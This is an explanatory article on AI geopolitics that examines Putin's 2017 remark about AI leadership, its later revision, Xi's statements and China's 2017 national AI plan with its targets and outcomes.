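# Why Russian and Chinese state AI strategies alarm Western governments

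## What it means for a country to lead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a computer program. Most of it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2017 Western governments have increasingly treated AI as a contest between great powers, with China and Russia as the rivals. They cite Russian and Chinese leaders' statements, the goals of both states' plans, and their armed forces' use of commercial technology. Much of the argument depends on what "leadership" means. A country can be ahead in AI in some ways and behind in others, and politicians who warn of losing the lead often don't say which kind of lead they mean.

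### Models, weights and compute

Companies and states usually compete over models. A model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains it by feeding it huge amounts of text, pictures or other data and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Models can lose that status quickly, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did: it was at the frontier in 2023 and is now far behind.

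American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, and the developer cannot take it back. This matters in Russia, where the internet company Yandex offers foreign models alongside its own on its cloud platform. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the tokens (fragments of words) that the platform's customers processed in the first half of 2026. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, handled 21.2%, and China's DeepSeek 13.5%. An open-weight model from the American company OpenAI handled another 7.5%, even though Russia is under American sanctions.

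Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, put the world's stock at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Governments can control compute more easily than ideas or weights because chips are physical goods that come from few factories and pass through customs.

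### Why the technology is hard to fence off

Economists call AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, which means it affects wealth and power through its use in many sectors, most of them outside research. The country that invents such a technology does not necessarily gain the most from it. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and the same engineering often serves both.

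Image recognition has both civilian and military uses. In a factory, a camera photographs each metal part on a conveyor belt. A neural network trained on thousands of pictures of sound and scratched parts draws a box around any flaw, and a mechanical arm pushes the flawed part off the belt. The same kind of network, trained on aerial pictures of lorries and tanks and run on a chip small enough for a drone, will draw a box around a vehicle. If the network's output is connected to the steering, the drone can keep following the vehicle after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. The two systems differ in their training pictures and in what their output controls. An outsider who sees only the purchase of chips, or a research paper on spotting small objects, can't tell which system they are for.

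### Four meanings of leadership

"AI leadership" can mean having the best models, the most compute, the widest adoption across the economy and population, or the strongest military use. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), observers used to frame the US-China competition mainly around who had the better model and more compute, but it has since become a broader test of each country's economy and government.

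The American and Chinese governments also give these meanings different weight. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, describes the United States as preoccupied with building superior AI first, and China with state control and domestic use. This is a journalist's simplification, since both governments pursue all four kinds of lead. But it does fit China's target, cited in the article, of integrating AI across 90% of its economy by 2030, which has no American counterpart.

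The table gives one indicator for each meaning. The figure for military use is only a proxy, and a poor one.

| Meaning | Indicator | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Top score on the Intelligence Index, September 2026 | 53 | 44 (best open-weight models) | None among the leaders |
| Most compute | Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No figure |
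| Widest adoption | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | 9.5% |
| Strongest military use | Share of the global drone market (proxy) | No separate figure | Over 70%, from one company | No separate figure |

The model scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines each model's results on a set of tests into one number. The newsletter The Code reproduced the September results. In one of the tests, models carry out 657 business tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. The order at the top changes every few weeks, and by late October Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, also an American model, first on a new version of the index. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Chinese models have trailed by an average of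 seven months since 2023.

The gap looks smaller on other tests. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Stanford survey, wrote that by March 2026 China had nearly closed it on Arena, a ranking built from people's votes between competing answers. In May 2023, the best American model had scored more than 1,300 there and the best Chinese model under 1,000. Arena voters mostly judge single replies, while the Intelligence Index includes long, multi-step tasks, so Chinese models may come closest on everyday questions and fall further behind on harder jobs. The two sets of results also come from different dates, so the comparison is loose.

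The gap in compute is much larger. The shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, and China's 10% includes the chips it makes. China's true share may well be higher. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using other Epoch AI data on large computing clusters, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Still, the count would have to be off by a factor of seven to change the order. There is no share to report for Russia, but bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) described an industry that Western sanctions had kept short of advanced computing power.

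The most surprising ranking is by adoption. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States ranks 21st, behind Hungary and Taiwan, while the United Arab Emirates leads, with 70.1% of working-age adults using generative AI. A country can build the best models even if most of its people don't use them. The American share is still nearly twice the Chinese one, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that these figures are modelled estimates, not survey results. Microsoft observes mainly Windows computers, scales the numbers up to cover phones, and counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once in the period. Its coverage is limited in Russia and parts of China. The list of tools includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's chatbot but omits Doubao, a very popular chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance,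 so the estimate for China is probably too low.

The Microsoft table also leaves out factories. According to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. China ranks first if adoption is measured by machines at work, but measuring it by people's use of chatbots puts the United States ahead of China and some twenty countries ahead of the United States. Neither measure is wrong. China's strategy leans towards industry, so a Chinese official could reasonably object to the Microsoft table.

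Military use is the hardest of the four to judge, because armed forces disclose little about which AI systems they field and even less about how well these work. The drone figure in the table, which VandeHei also gives, is for DJI, a Chinese maker of mostly civilian drones. It measures a capacity to build dual-use hardware cheaply and in large numbers rather than how well the Chinese military uses AI. China has not fought a major war in decades. Russia has been fighting one since 2022, in which both sides use enormous numbers of drones, and it would rank far higher on combat experience than it does in the rest of the table.

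In everything else Russia is a distant third, or lower. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat, one of the country's best-known models, a niche product for the domestic market and above all for the state sector. Kiselev, an economist, blames weak property rights and concentrated political power, along with the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. Russian industry leaders were more optimistic in September 2025, when they told the newspaper Kommersant that the country was about six months behind its competitors. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Yandex figures, which show that paying customers used Chinese models for more than a third of their processing even though a domestic product was available. The Russian market is also small, with AI software sales of 25 billion roubles (about $318 million) in 2025, according to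 bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*.

The United States leads in models and compute by every measure used here, and China leads in robots and drone manufacturing. Russia matters almost entirely because of its military use of AI. Western ministers who group Russia and China together as AI rivals are therefore describing two quite different problems.

### Strategies, forecasts and speeches

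Much of the evidence about intentions comes from state AI strategies, which are governments' plans for what they want from the technology and how they mean to get it. A full strategy includes targets with dates, funding, institutions responsible for the results, and rules for developers and users. China's five-year plan of March 2026, for example, mentions AI 52 times according to VandeHei, five times as many as the previous plan, and has a whole chapter on computing power. Russia has had a national strategy since 2019, but according to bne IntelliNews it adopted its first law regulating AI only in late July 2026.

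A forecast, unlike a target, states what someone expects to happen, and it can prove wrong without anyone having failed. A speech may express a wish, flatter an audience or warn a rival, and it commits no budget. Foreign readers easily miss these distinctions. "We aim to lead by 2030" is a target, but when quoted abroad it soon turns into "they will lead by 2030". A target is good evidence of what a government wants but weak evidence of what it will achieve. A strategy without money and institutions behind it is little more than a speech, so these are better evidence of what the government will achieve.

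### Race framing and the security dilemma

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states in which one side's gain is the other's loss. VandeHei sums up the strongest American version as the claim that the first nation to reach true superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "wins everything". If that is right, only the best model matters, and a country seven months behind has lost. If AI is more like electricity, inventing it seven months earlier matters less than putting it to use over the following twenty years. Much of the disagreement over policy depends on which of these two views a person holds.

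Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, doubts that "race" is the right metaphor, because the Americans are sprinting towards one finish line and the Chinese are running a marathon towards another. A summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this difference partly to necessity, since industry constraints and government policy both push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. Still, VandeHei reports that both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win the coming decades economically and militarily.

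The idea of AI leadership as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss fits the trade in models badly, because a Russian firm that runs Qwen or OpenAI's open-weight model gains from foreign progress. It fits military use better, because an advantage in finding and hitting targets is necessarily an advantage over an opponent.

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose one government restricts chip sales because it fears how a rival's army might use the chips. The rival sees this as an attempt to hold back its whole economy and spends heavily on making its own. The first government takes the spending as proof that its fear was justified and tightens the restrictions. This can go on for years even if neither side wants a conflict.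 Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse, because a new data centre might serve hospitals or missile designers, and a cautious defence ministry will plan for the military use. The dilemma does not explain every case, since some states do have aggressive aims and others are right to fear them.

### Eight cases

The Western argument rests mostly on eight cases. For each, we need to ask what someone actually said or did, how Western governments read it, and whether the evidence supports that reading.

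- Vladimir Putin remarked in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Western politicians have quoted it ever since, often as a statement of Russian policy.
- China published a national AI plan in the same year, with targets up to 2030. The issue is whether it was a bid for dominance, and how much of it came true.
- The People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of China's Communist Party, buys from commercial AI suppliers. Purchasing records can show how far civilian technology reaches it.
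- Russia has both a national strategy and a war in Ukraine, and the two give very different impressions of its abilities.
- The US National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress created, made the case that America must stay ahead.
- Washington has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Its stated aim was military, and Beijing read the limits as economic containment.
- NATO, the European Union and Britain each responded in their own way, with differing views of who the threat was.
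- American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in 2026, which tested whether two governments that each fear the other's lead can agree on anything.

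## Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

The best-known evidence of Russian ambitions in AI is one sentence that President Vladimir Putin said to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. He was speaking during a broadcast "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region, north-east of Moscow. According to Kremlin.ru's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), the organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. The pupils saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre, 3D printing and telemedicine before Putin talked about choosing a career.

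Putin's opening remarks to the pupils were about competition and did not mention AI. He acknowledged that some countries had far larger populations than Russia, and that some had better technology and more effective administration. He said Russia therefore needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty, and added that he was talking about competitors, not enemies.

### What Putin said

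Putin spoke about AI later, in conversation with the pupils. The Kremlin's English transcript covers only the opening remarks, so most foreign readers knew his comments on AI from news reports. He called AI the future of all mankind and said it brought huge opportunities, but also threats that are hard to foresee. He then said that the one who took the lead in AI would be "ruler of the world". But he added that nobody should hold such a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share the technology with the whole world, as it already shared nuclear technology.

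Putin argued that leadership in AI would bring enormous power, that no one should hold that power alone, and that Russia would therefore share its AI technology. The word "therefore" joins the last two points in the original Russian. Quotations that stop after "ruler of the world" leave out this conclusion.

The subject of Putin's Russian sentence is "the one who", which could be a person, a company or a state. His word for ruler, *vlastelin*, is bookish and slightly grand, and suits a talk to teenagers better than a strategy document. Russians know it from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

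The Associated Press reported Putin's warning about monopoly and his offer to share, along with a prediction about war that later quotations nearly always omit. He predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have no choice but to surrender. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, but neither army has surrendered after losing drones.

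Putin's offer to share deserves some scepticism. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, shares its technology mostly by selling power stations, often on Russian credit. At Akkuyu in Turkey, it set out to build, own and run the plant. Customers get electricity but depend on Moscow for decades. If Putin meant the comparison with nuclear technology seriously, Russian AI leadership would have given other countries access on Russian terms, which is much less generous than the remark sounds but still different from a plan to rule the world.

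### How the sentence travelled

Russia's state broadcaster was among the first to sharpen the remark. The introduction to RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017) said Putin told the pupils that whoever masters AI "first" would rule, turning a remark about leadership into one about a race. Three days later, Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), in Fortune, reported that Putin had declared "control" of AI crucial to global power. The Verge put "the nation that leads in AI" in its headline. Each change was small and defensible, but together they made the remark sound much more like state doctrine.

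Elon Musk drew more attention to the remark on 4 September, when he wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then published a commentary in whose title he declared both Putin and Musk right. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power with Putin's quotation, which by then had become a standard way to begin a paper on the subject.

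Putin's remark served a different purpose once it entered official writing. Allen and Horowitz had used it mainly to introduce their own argument that AI would affect the balance of power. It hardly matters to that argument who made the remark. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, used it as evidence about Russia. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* stated that Putin had "publicly announced Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies", and gave the "rule the world" line as the announcement. Russia did intend to pursue AI, but the quoted line does not announce that intent. The report also described China's 2017 plan, which set dated targets, so a remark at a school event and a government programme appeared as comparable evidence.

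The quotation was still in use in July 2026, when the website TechRadar made it a "quote of the day". *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented Putin as someone who had long seen AI as the path to dominance.

### From a statement to an intention, and from there to a capability

Treating the remark as alarming requires inferring what the Russian state intended from what Putin said, and what Russia could do from what it intended.

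The remark is weak evidence that Russia had a settled plan to dominate the world through AI. It is a general claim about whoever leads in AI, and Putin spoke of Russia leading only as a possibility. He committed no money, named no ministry and set no date. Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until two years later.

Putin's public statements can be real warnings because he makes Russia's largest decisions. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and seven months later Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Western readers who had dismissed the essay as amateur history were wrong. But the essay named a country, set out a grievance and was consistent with years of Russian pressure on Ukraine, including the seizure of Crimea. The 2017 remark had no such target and, outside the armed forces, little policy behind it.

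*Putin to Russian students*, a report by EWDN, a news service on the East European technology business, set the remark beside a plan that the Russian defence ministry had announced in April 2017 to give the army AI-powered robotic units by 2025. The plan is much better evidence of intention than anything Putin told the pupils, because a ministry with a budget had set a date for it. But Russia then had far to go, and Allen pointed out in the same report that people still operated its military robots and drones by remote control.

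Observers could already tell in September 2017 that Russia wanted military AI and did not yet have much of it. Putin's remark added almost nothing on either point, but it showed Western readers that he personally thought the technology important. That matters somewhat in Russia, where ministries and state companies tend to follow the president's interests.

The second inference failed again, more plainly, in November 2026. After meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Putin told reporters that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT на русском's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the model rankings or with the models Yandex's own customers choose to run. Hardly anyone believes it, though Western analysts would have to if they treated Putin's statements as a guide to Russian capability.

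### Did Putin take it back in 2026?

On 26 November 2026, a week after Shenzhen, Putin returned to the remark at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank. Russian news sites published opposite accounts of what he said about it.

In Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро [sic] — Путин* ("The country that leads in AI will become ruler of the world", 2026), Putin warned that the leading countries would rule and reminded the audience that he had said so ten years earlier. *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* ("Putin revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI", 2026), from the business news outlet RBC (РБК), reports that he now held that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which requires people and autonomous systems to work together.

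*Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, by a correspondent for the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, is the fullest account and supports RBC. It gives Putin's remarks in order. He recalled saying about ten years earlier that the country that took the lead in AI would rule the world. He then said that the situation had since changed radically and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or sustainable development.

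Infox's version is consistent with this. Its only direct quotation on the subject is Putin's reminder that he said it ten years ago, which is how the passage begins. Infox published its item at 18:43, nineteen minutes after the time on Коммерсантъ's short notice of the speech, *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). The Infox reporter seems to have mistaken the first half of a "once I said, but now" statement for the whole. So Putin revised the claim, and Infox was wrong. People made a similar mistake in 2017, when they quoted the opening of a thought and dropped the rest.

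RIA Novosti, a state news agency, produced a smaller example on the same day. In the summary of its article *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026), Putin calls AI an even more powerful *orudiye*, or tool, for creating things and for doing harm, including in war. The headline instead uses *oruzhiye*, or weapon, which differs by one letter in Russian. A foreign journalist who read only the headline would have had another alarming quotation.

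Putin's view of what AI leadership means has changed. In 2017 he spoke as if being ahead in the technology settled everything. In 2026 he emphasized putting it to use, which is closer to the idea of AI as a general-purpose technology. This view is also convenient for the president of a country with no frontier model, because it implies that Russia has not lost by lacking the best one.

Most of the rest of the speech, as Anadolu reported it, concerned dependence on foreign technology. Putin said Russia must not end up again in a situation where someone presses a button and everything stops working, presumably referring to the Western software companies that left after the invasion of Ukraine. In his view, models trained on foreign values were quietly shaping the thinking of millions of people, so "sovereignty" applied to how Russians think as well as to their technology. He asked the government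 for measures, including legislation, to speed up the use of Russian models, and wanted phone users to be able to choose them on every mobile operating system. The proposals also included an update of the national AI strategy.

Putin also described practical limits that fit badly with the idea of ruling the world through AI. He said that the cost of advanced models kept rising, that shortages of electricity and weak grids were making it harder for countries to compete, and that nobody could guarantee the huge investments would pay off, a risk the banks financing them should take into account. He proposed more nuclear power stations, large and small, and data centres that the state and private companies would build together. He also said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had begun to replace junior staff in many fields and would replace mid-level staff too, and he presented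 this partly as an answer to Russia's shortage of workers.

Putin's objection to an AI monopoly has changed little since 2017. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that in November 2023 he warned against letting the West develop one, and complained that some Western search engines and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture. Life.ru's *Путин* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 he told an investment forum that it was practically impossible to keep AI within a single corporation, and that its benefits depended less and less on who owned it. This is a natural position for a country that is behind, since Russia gains if no one can keep the technology to themselves. Open-weight models from China and America have already given it some of that benefit.

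### What Xi and American presidents have said

Xi Jinping has set out his view of AI at the regular study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of China's Communist Party. A specialist lectures, Xi then explains what the party should do, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. These sessions are a more useful guide to policy than a school lesson because the people listening run ministries and provinces, so Xi's words work as instructions.

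At the October 2018 session, Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries follow it as a flock follows the bird in front. He said that developing it faster would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted the core technologies firmly in China's hands, and told officials to study the risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

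By the second session, in April 2025, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for more than two years. Xi acknowledged that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, and said it had to catch up in advanced chips and basic software. He called for self-reliance, with the state concentrating the country's resources and a strong emphasis on practical use. He also said AI could be an international public good, and promised to help poorer countries build their own abilities.

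Xi has said publicly that AI matters greatly to competition between states and that China intends to gain the initiative. For Western governments, his instructions are far stronger evidence than Putin's sentence that a rival takes AI seriously, because a published plan with targets already backed them. Xi's stated aims are the initiative, independence and economic strength, and neither summary contains anything like "ruler of the world".

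American presidents have used stronger language. Trump signed an order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI in February 2019. Joe Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing AI. Days later, back in office, Trump signed another order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. By the standard of evidence that the Congressional Research Service applied to Putin, Washington had announced an intention to dominate, and in a far more binding form than Putin's remark, because executive orders direct government agencies.

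American officials would answer that the United States seeks dominance for a different purpose. The 2025 order ties it to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and the United States is a democracy with courts and a free press that can restrain its government. These are fair reasons for an American ally to fear US leadership less than Chinese or Russian leadership, but they won't reassure Beijing or Moscow, whose planners have to consider what an American lead would let Washington do to them. Each government can read the others' published ambitions, which worsens the security dilemma.

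The Russian, Chinese and American governments all treat AI as decisive for national power, and each says that others will benefit if it leads. Putin offered to share know-how, Xi speaks of a public good, and in the Action Plan the United States promises its technology to allies. China and Russia also fear depending on foreign technology, which the United States mostly doesn't have to worry about because it is the main supplier of advanced AI. Putin made the remark about ruling the world, but he has also long campaigned against monopoly. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that he told the pupils in Yaroslavl that other countries had better technology.

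## China's 2017 national plan for AI and what became of it

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. Western politicians and analysts mostly cite the plan for its aim of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but the document is long and uneven, and it is mostly about factories, hospitals, courts, farms and universities. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, provides the whole plan in English.

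### Where the plan came from

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, AlphaGo made Chinese officials worry that Western AI was superior, which helped persuade them to give the technology strong state support. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) quotes a publication by the Chinese armed forces' joint command centre that cited the victory over Lee as proof of AI's "enormous potential" in combat command and decision-making.

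The American government also contributed to the plan unintentionally. In late 2016 the White House published three reports on AI, which dealt mostly with research funding, regulation and jobs. CNAS found that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and analyse such reports. The Chinese plan stated that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy to compete and to protect their security. By then a new American administration had taken office and done little with the reports, so China was responding partly to an American strategy that hardly existed yet. American officials later cited the Chinese plan as a reason for the United States to have a national AI strategy.

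The plan also had a bureaucratic motive. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated it, noted in their commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, that the Ministry of Science and Technology had been losing influence. The plan linked AI to almost every Chinese science programme and put the office responsible for implementing the plan inside that ministry.

### The reasoning

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan described AI as a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to give China a first-mover advantage. A country that moves early can set technical standards, win customers and train specialists before its rivals do. China had come late to computer chips and operating systems, where foreign companies were already entrenched, but AI was new enough that China could start almost even with its competitors.

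The plan ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents, claimed a lead in speech and image recognition, and counted the country's huge supply of data and large home market as advantages. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lagged in high-end chips and software, and had far too few top specialists.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan gave mostly domestic reasons for wanting AI. Economic growth had slowed, the population was ageing and pollution was serious. The government expected AI to raise productivity, improve medical care and make public services more precise. The plan also said that China's position in national security and international competition had become more complex, and that the country had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative".

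### What the plan set out to do

The plan has six main tasks: research, industry, public services and security, civilian-military cooperation, infrastructure, and a set of large state science projects. Under research, it lists eight areas of theory, including machine learning, "swarm intelligence" (many people or machines solving a problem together) and computing modelled on the brain. It also lists eight key technologies, with language processing last. A month before the plan came out, researchers at Google had published the design behind today's large language models. Like almost everyone else at the time, the Chinese planners did not see its importance.

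Other measures were more practical. Universities were to open AI departments, and schools were to teach programming. The state would recruit leading scientists from abroad and help Chinese companies buy foreign firms or open laboratories overseas. It would also build fast mobile networks and supercomputing centres.

The plan's targets come in three steps.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
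| Position in the world | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and applications | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the primary innovation centre |
| Role in the economy | An important new source of growth | The main force behind industrial upgrading | Visible results across an "intelligent economy" and society |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion in 2017) | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
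| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First set of AI laws; the ability to assess AI security | More complete laws and norms |

The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 20% a year after 2020, which is fast but plausible for a young industry. The targets for related industries look much more like round numbers. They imply growth of 38% a year up to 2025 and then only 15%, and the plan gives no reason for the change.

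### Defence, safety and social control

The passage on military use is the shortest of the plan's six tasks, but it states directly that China meant its civilian AI to serve its armed forces, under the policy of military-civil fusion. It calls for regular exchange between universities, companies and arms makers, and for civilian researchers to join major defence projects. AI was to support command decisions, military simulation and equipment, and to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. The targets for 2025 and 2030 also list national defence among the uses of AI. The plan doesn't show how much technology actually crossed over. Elsa Kania, one of the translators, warned in the 2017 commentary that moving breakthroughs between civilian and military settings would not necessarily be easy.

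The passages on social control are the most disturbing part of the plan for a liberal reader. The plan described AI as a way for officials to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and act on them early, and called the technology irreplaceable for keeping society stable. It called for cameras that recognise people, new police products, and monitoring platforms for criminal investigation, counter-terrorism and neighbourhood management. It also proposed combining AI with blockchain, a kind of shared tamper-resistant record, in a new "social credit system" for judging trustworthiness.

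Much of this was soon in use. CNAS quotes a general of the People's Armed Police who boasted in 2018 about using face recognition and large databases in Xinjiang, the region where China has persecuted the Uighur minority on a huge scale. The general described the targets as terrorists. SenseTime, a leading Chinese computer vision company, supplied surveillance technology there and exported similar systems to Asia, Africa and Latin America. Western governments that objected to Chinese AI on human rights grounds could point to these uses as evidence of Beijing's intentions.

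The plan was an early attempt by a government to address AI safety. Its drafters listed job losses, invasions of privacy and legal confusion among the dangers. They wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and in China "controllable" also means controllable by the Communist Party. They proposed ways to trace who is responsible when a system does harm, a code of conduct for designers, and tests of how secure and explainable AI products are. Creemers and colleagues called this unusually farsighted but added that China's rules would reflect its own model of government.

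### How such a plan works

A Chinese national plan mainly signals priorities. The 2017 plan gives no total for state spending. The yuan figures in the table are hoped-for sales, mostly by private companies. One of the plan's basic principles is that the market should lead and companies should choose their own technical routes.

Ministries then write more specific plans. In December 2017 the industry ministry published a three-year programme, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), with product targets for 2020. Face recognition in busy scenes was to detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly. The best medical imaging systems were to find over 95% of certain common diseases, miss under 1% of cases and have a false alarm rate under 5%. The first two figures don't quite match, since a system that finds only 95% of cases misses 5%. A data-centre chip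 was to perform 128 trillion calculations a second, with more than one trillion per watt. Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in 2019, reached 256 trillion, twice the target. But it drew 310 watts, so it missed the efficiency target, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it.

Provinces and cities also write their own plans and provide much of the money. CNAS reported that at least two regional governments had each promised to invest 100 billion yuan in AI. Together, those promises exceed the national target for the core industry in 2020. But they cover several years and may not be spent in full, and local governments have reasons to announce large sums.

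Suppose a city official responsible for industry reads the national plan. The official's promotion depends partly on pleasing superiors, who now want AI. The official sets up an industrial park with low rents and tax relief, starts a partly public investment fund, and asks the police to try a local firm's cameras. No one in Beijing has ordered any of these steps or approved the firm. Dozens of other cities do much the same, so China ends up with many competing companies, some of them very good, and a lot of waste.

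The central government also picks companies to build national platforms that other firms can use. In November 2017 the science ministry named Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for managing cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined the list in 2018. Selection brought prestige and better access to officials and public contracts. But DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, was never on that list. A hedge fund manager founded it in 2023 with the fund's money. Creemers and colleagues had expected something like this in 2017. They wrote that private companies would probably put China at the forefront of several uses of AI, and that a government plan might not be the deciding factor.

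The state still has a strong influence on these companies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Charles Sun of Yale describes how this influence works through prices. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu, a model developer, needed no order to adapt its models to Chinese chips. It did so before the latest five-year plan was final because public customers increasingly required it.

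Local enthusiasm is hard to control, though. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the same collection that local governments raced to build data centres, often without checking whether anyone would use them or whether the power grid could supply them. Beijing's own signals helped to start this boom, and it has spent recent years trying to restrain it.

### Did China meet its targets?

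Whether China has met the plan's yuan targets depends on how analysts count, because the plan defines neither "core" nor "related" industries. For core industries, analysts usually count the sales of companies whose main product is AI, such as specialised chips, software platforms and recognition systems. For related industries, they estimate how much business AI has "driven" elsewhere. They must decide, for example, how much of a car's price to credit to its driving software.

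China met the plan's 2020 target for the core AI industry by two estimates. The consultancy iResearch put the industry at about 151 billion yuan that year, just over the target, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put it at about 300 billion, twice the target. Only iResearch's estimate also covers related industries, which it put at about 573 billion yuan, little more than half the plan's target of one trillion.

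China also passed the 2025 target for the core industry, 400 billion yuan, ahead of schedule. The state institute's estimate for 2023 was already 578 billion. In January 2026 the industry ministry said it expected the 2025 total to exceed 1.2 trillion, which would beat the 2030 target as well and mean the industry had doubled since 2023. The boom in generative AI explains part of the increase, but looser counting may explain some of it too, since published Chinese figures for 2024 range from 700 to 900 billion.

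These are sales figures, and adding up sales counts some value more than once. If a chipmaker sells a chip for 100 yuan, a manufacturer sells a server containing it for 150, and a cloud company uses the server to sell services worth 200, total sales are 450 yuan, but the three companies together added at most 200 yuan of value. The industry's "scale" therefore can't be compared directly with China's economic output, which statisticians measure as value added.

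The targets for China's position in the world are harder to check. The plan called for China's AI industry to be in the "first echelon" internationally by 2020. According to CNAS, Chinese leaders thought they had achieved this by mid-2018. CNAS cited a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing that ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital. Allen agreed, but noted that more than half of the Chinese papers had foreign co-authors. He also noted that the drone maker DJI, one of China's great successes, wrote its flight software in California and bought nearly 35% of its components, by value, from the United States.

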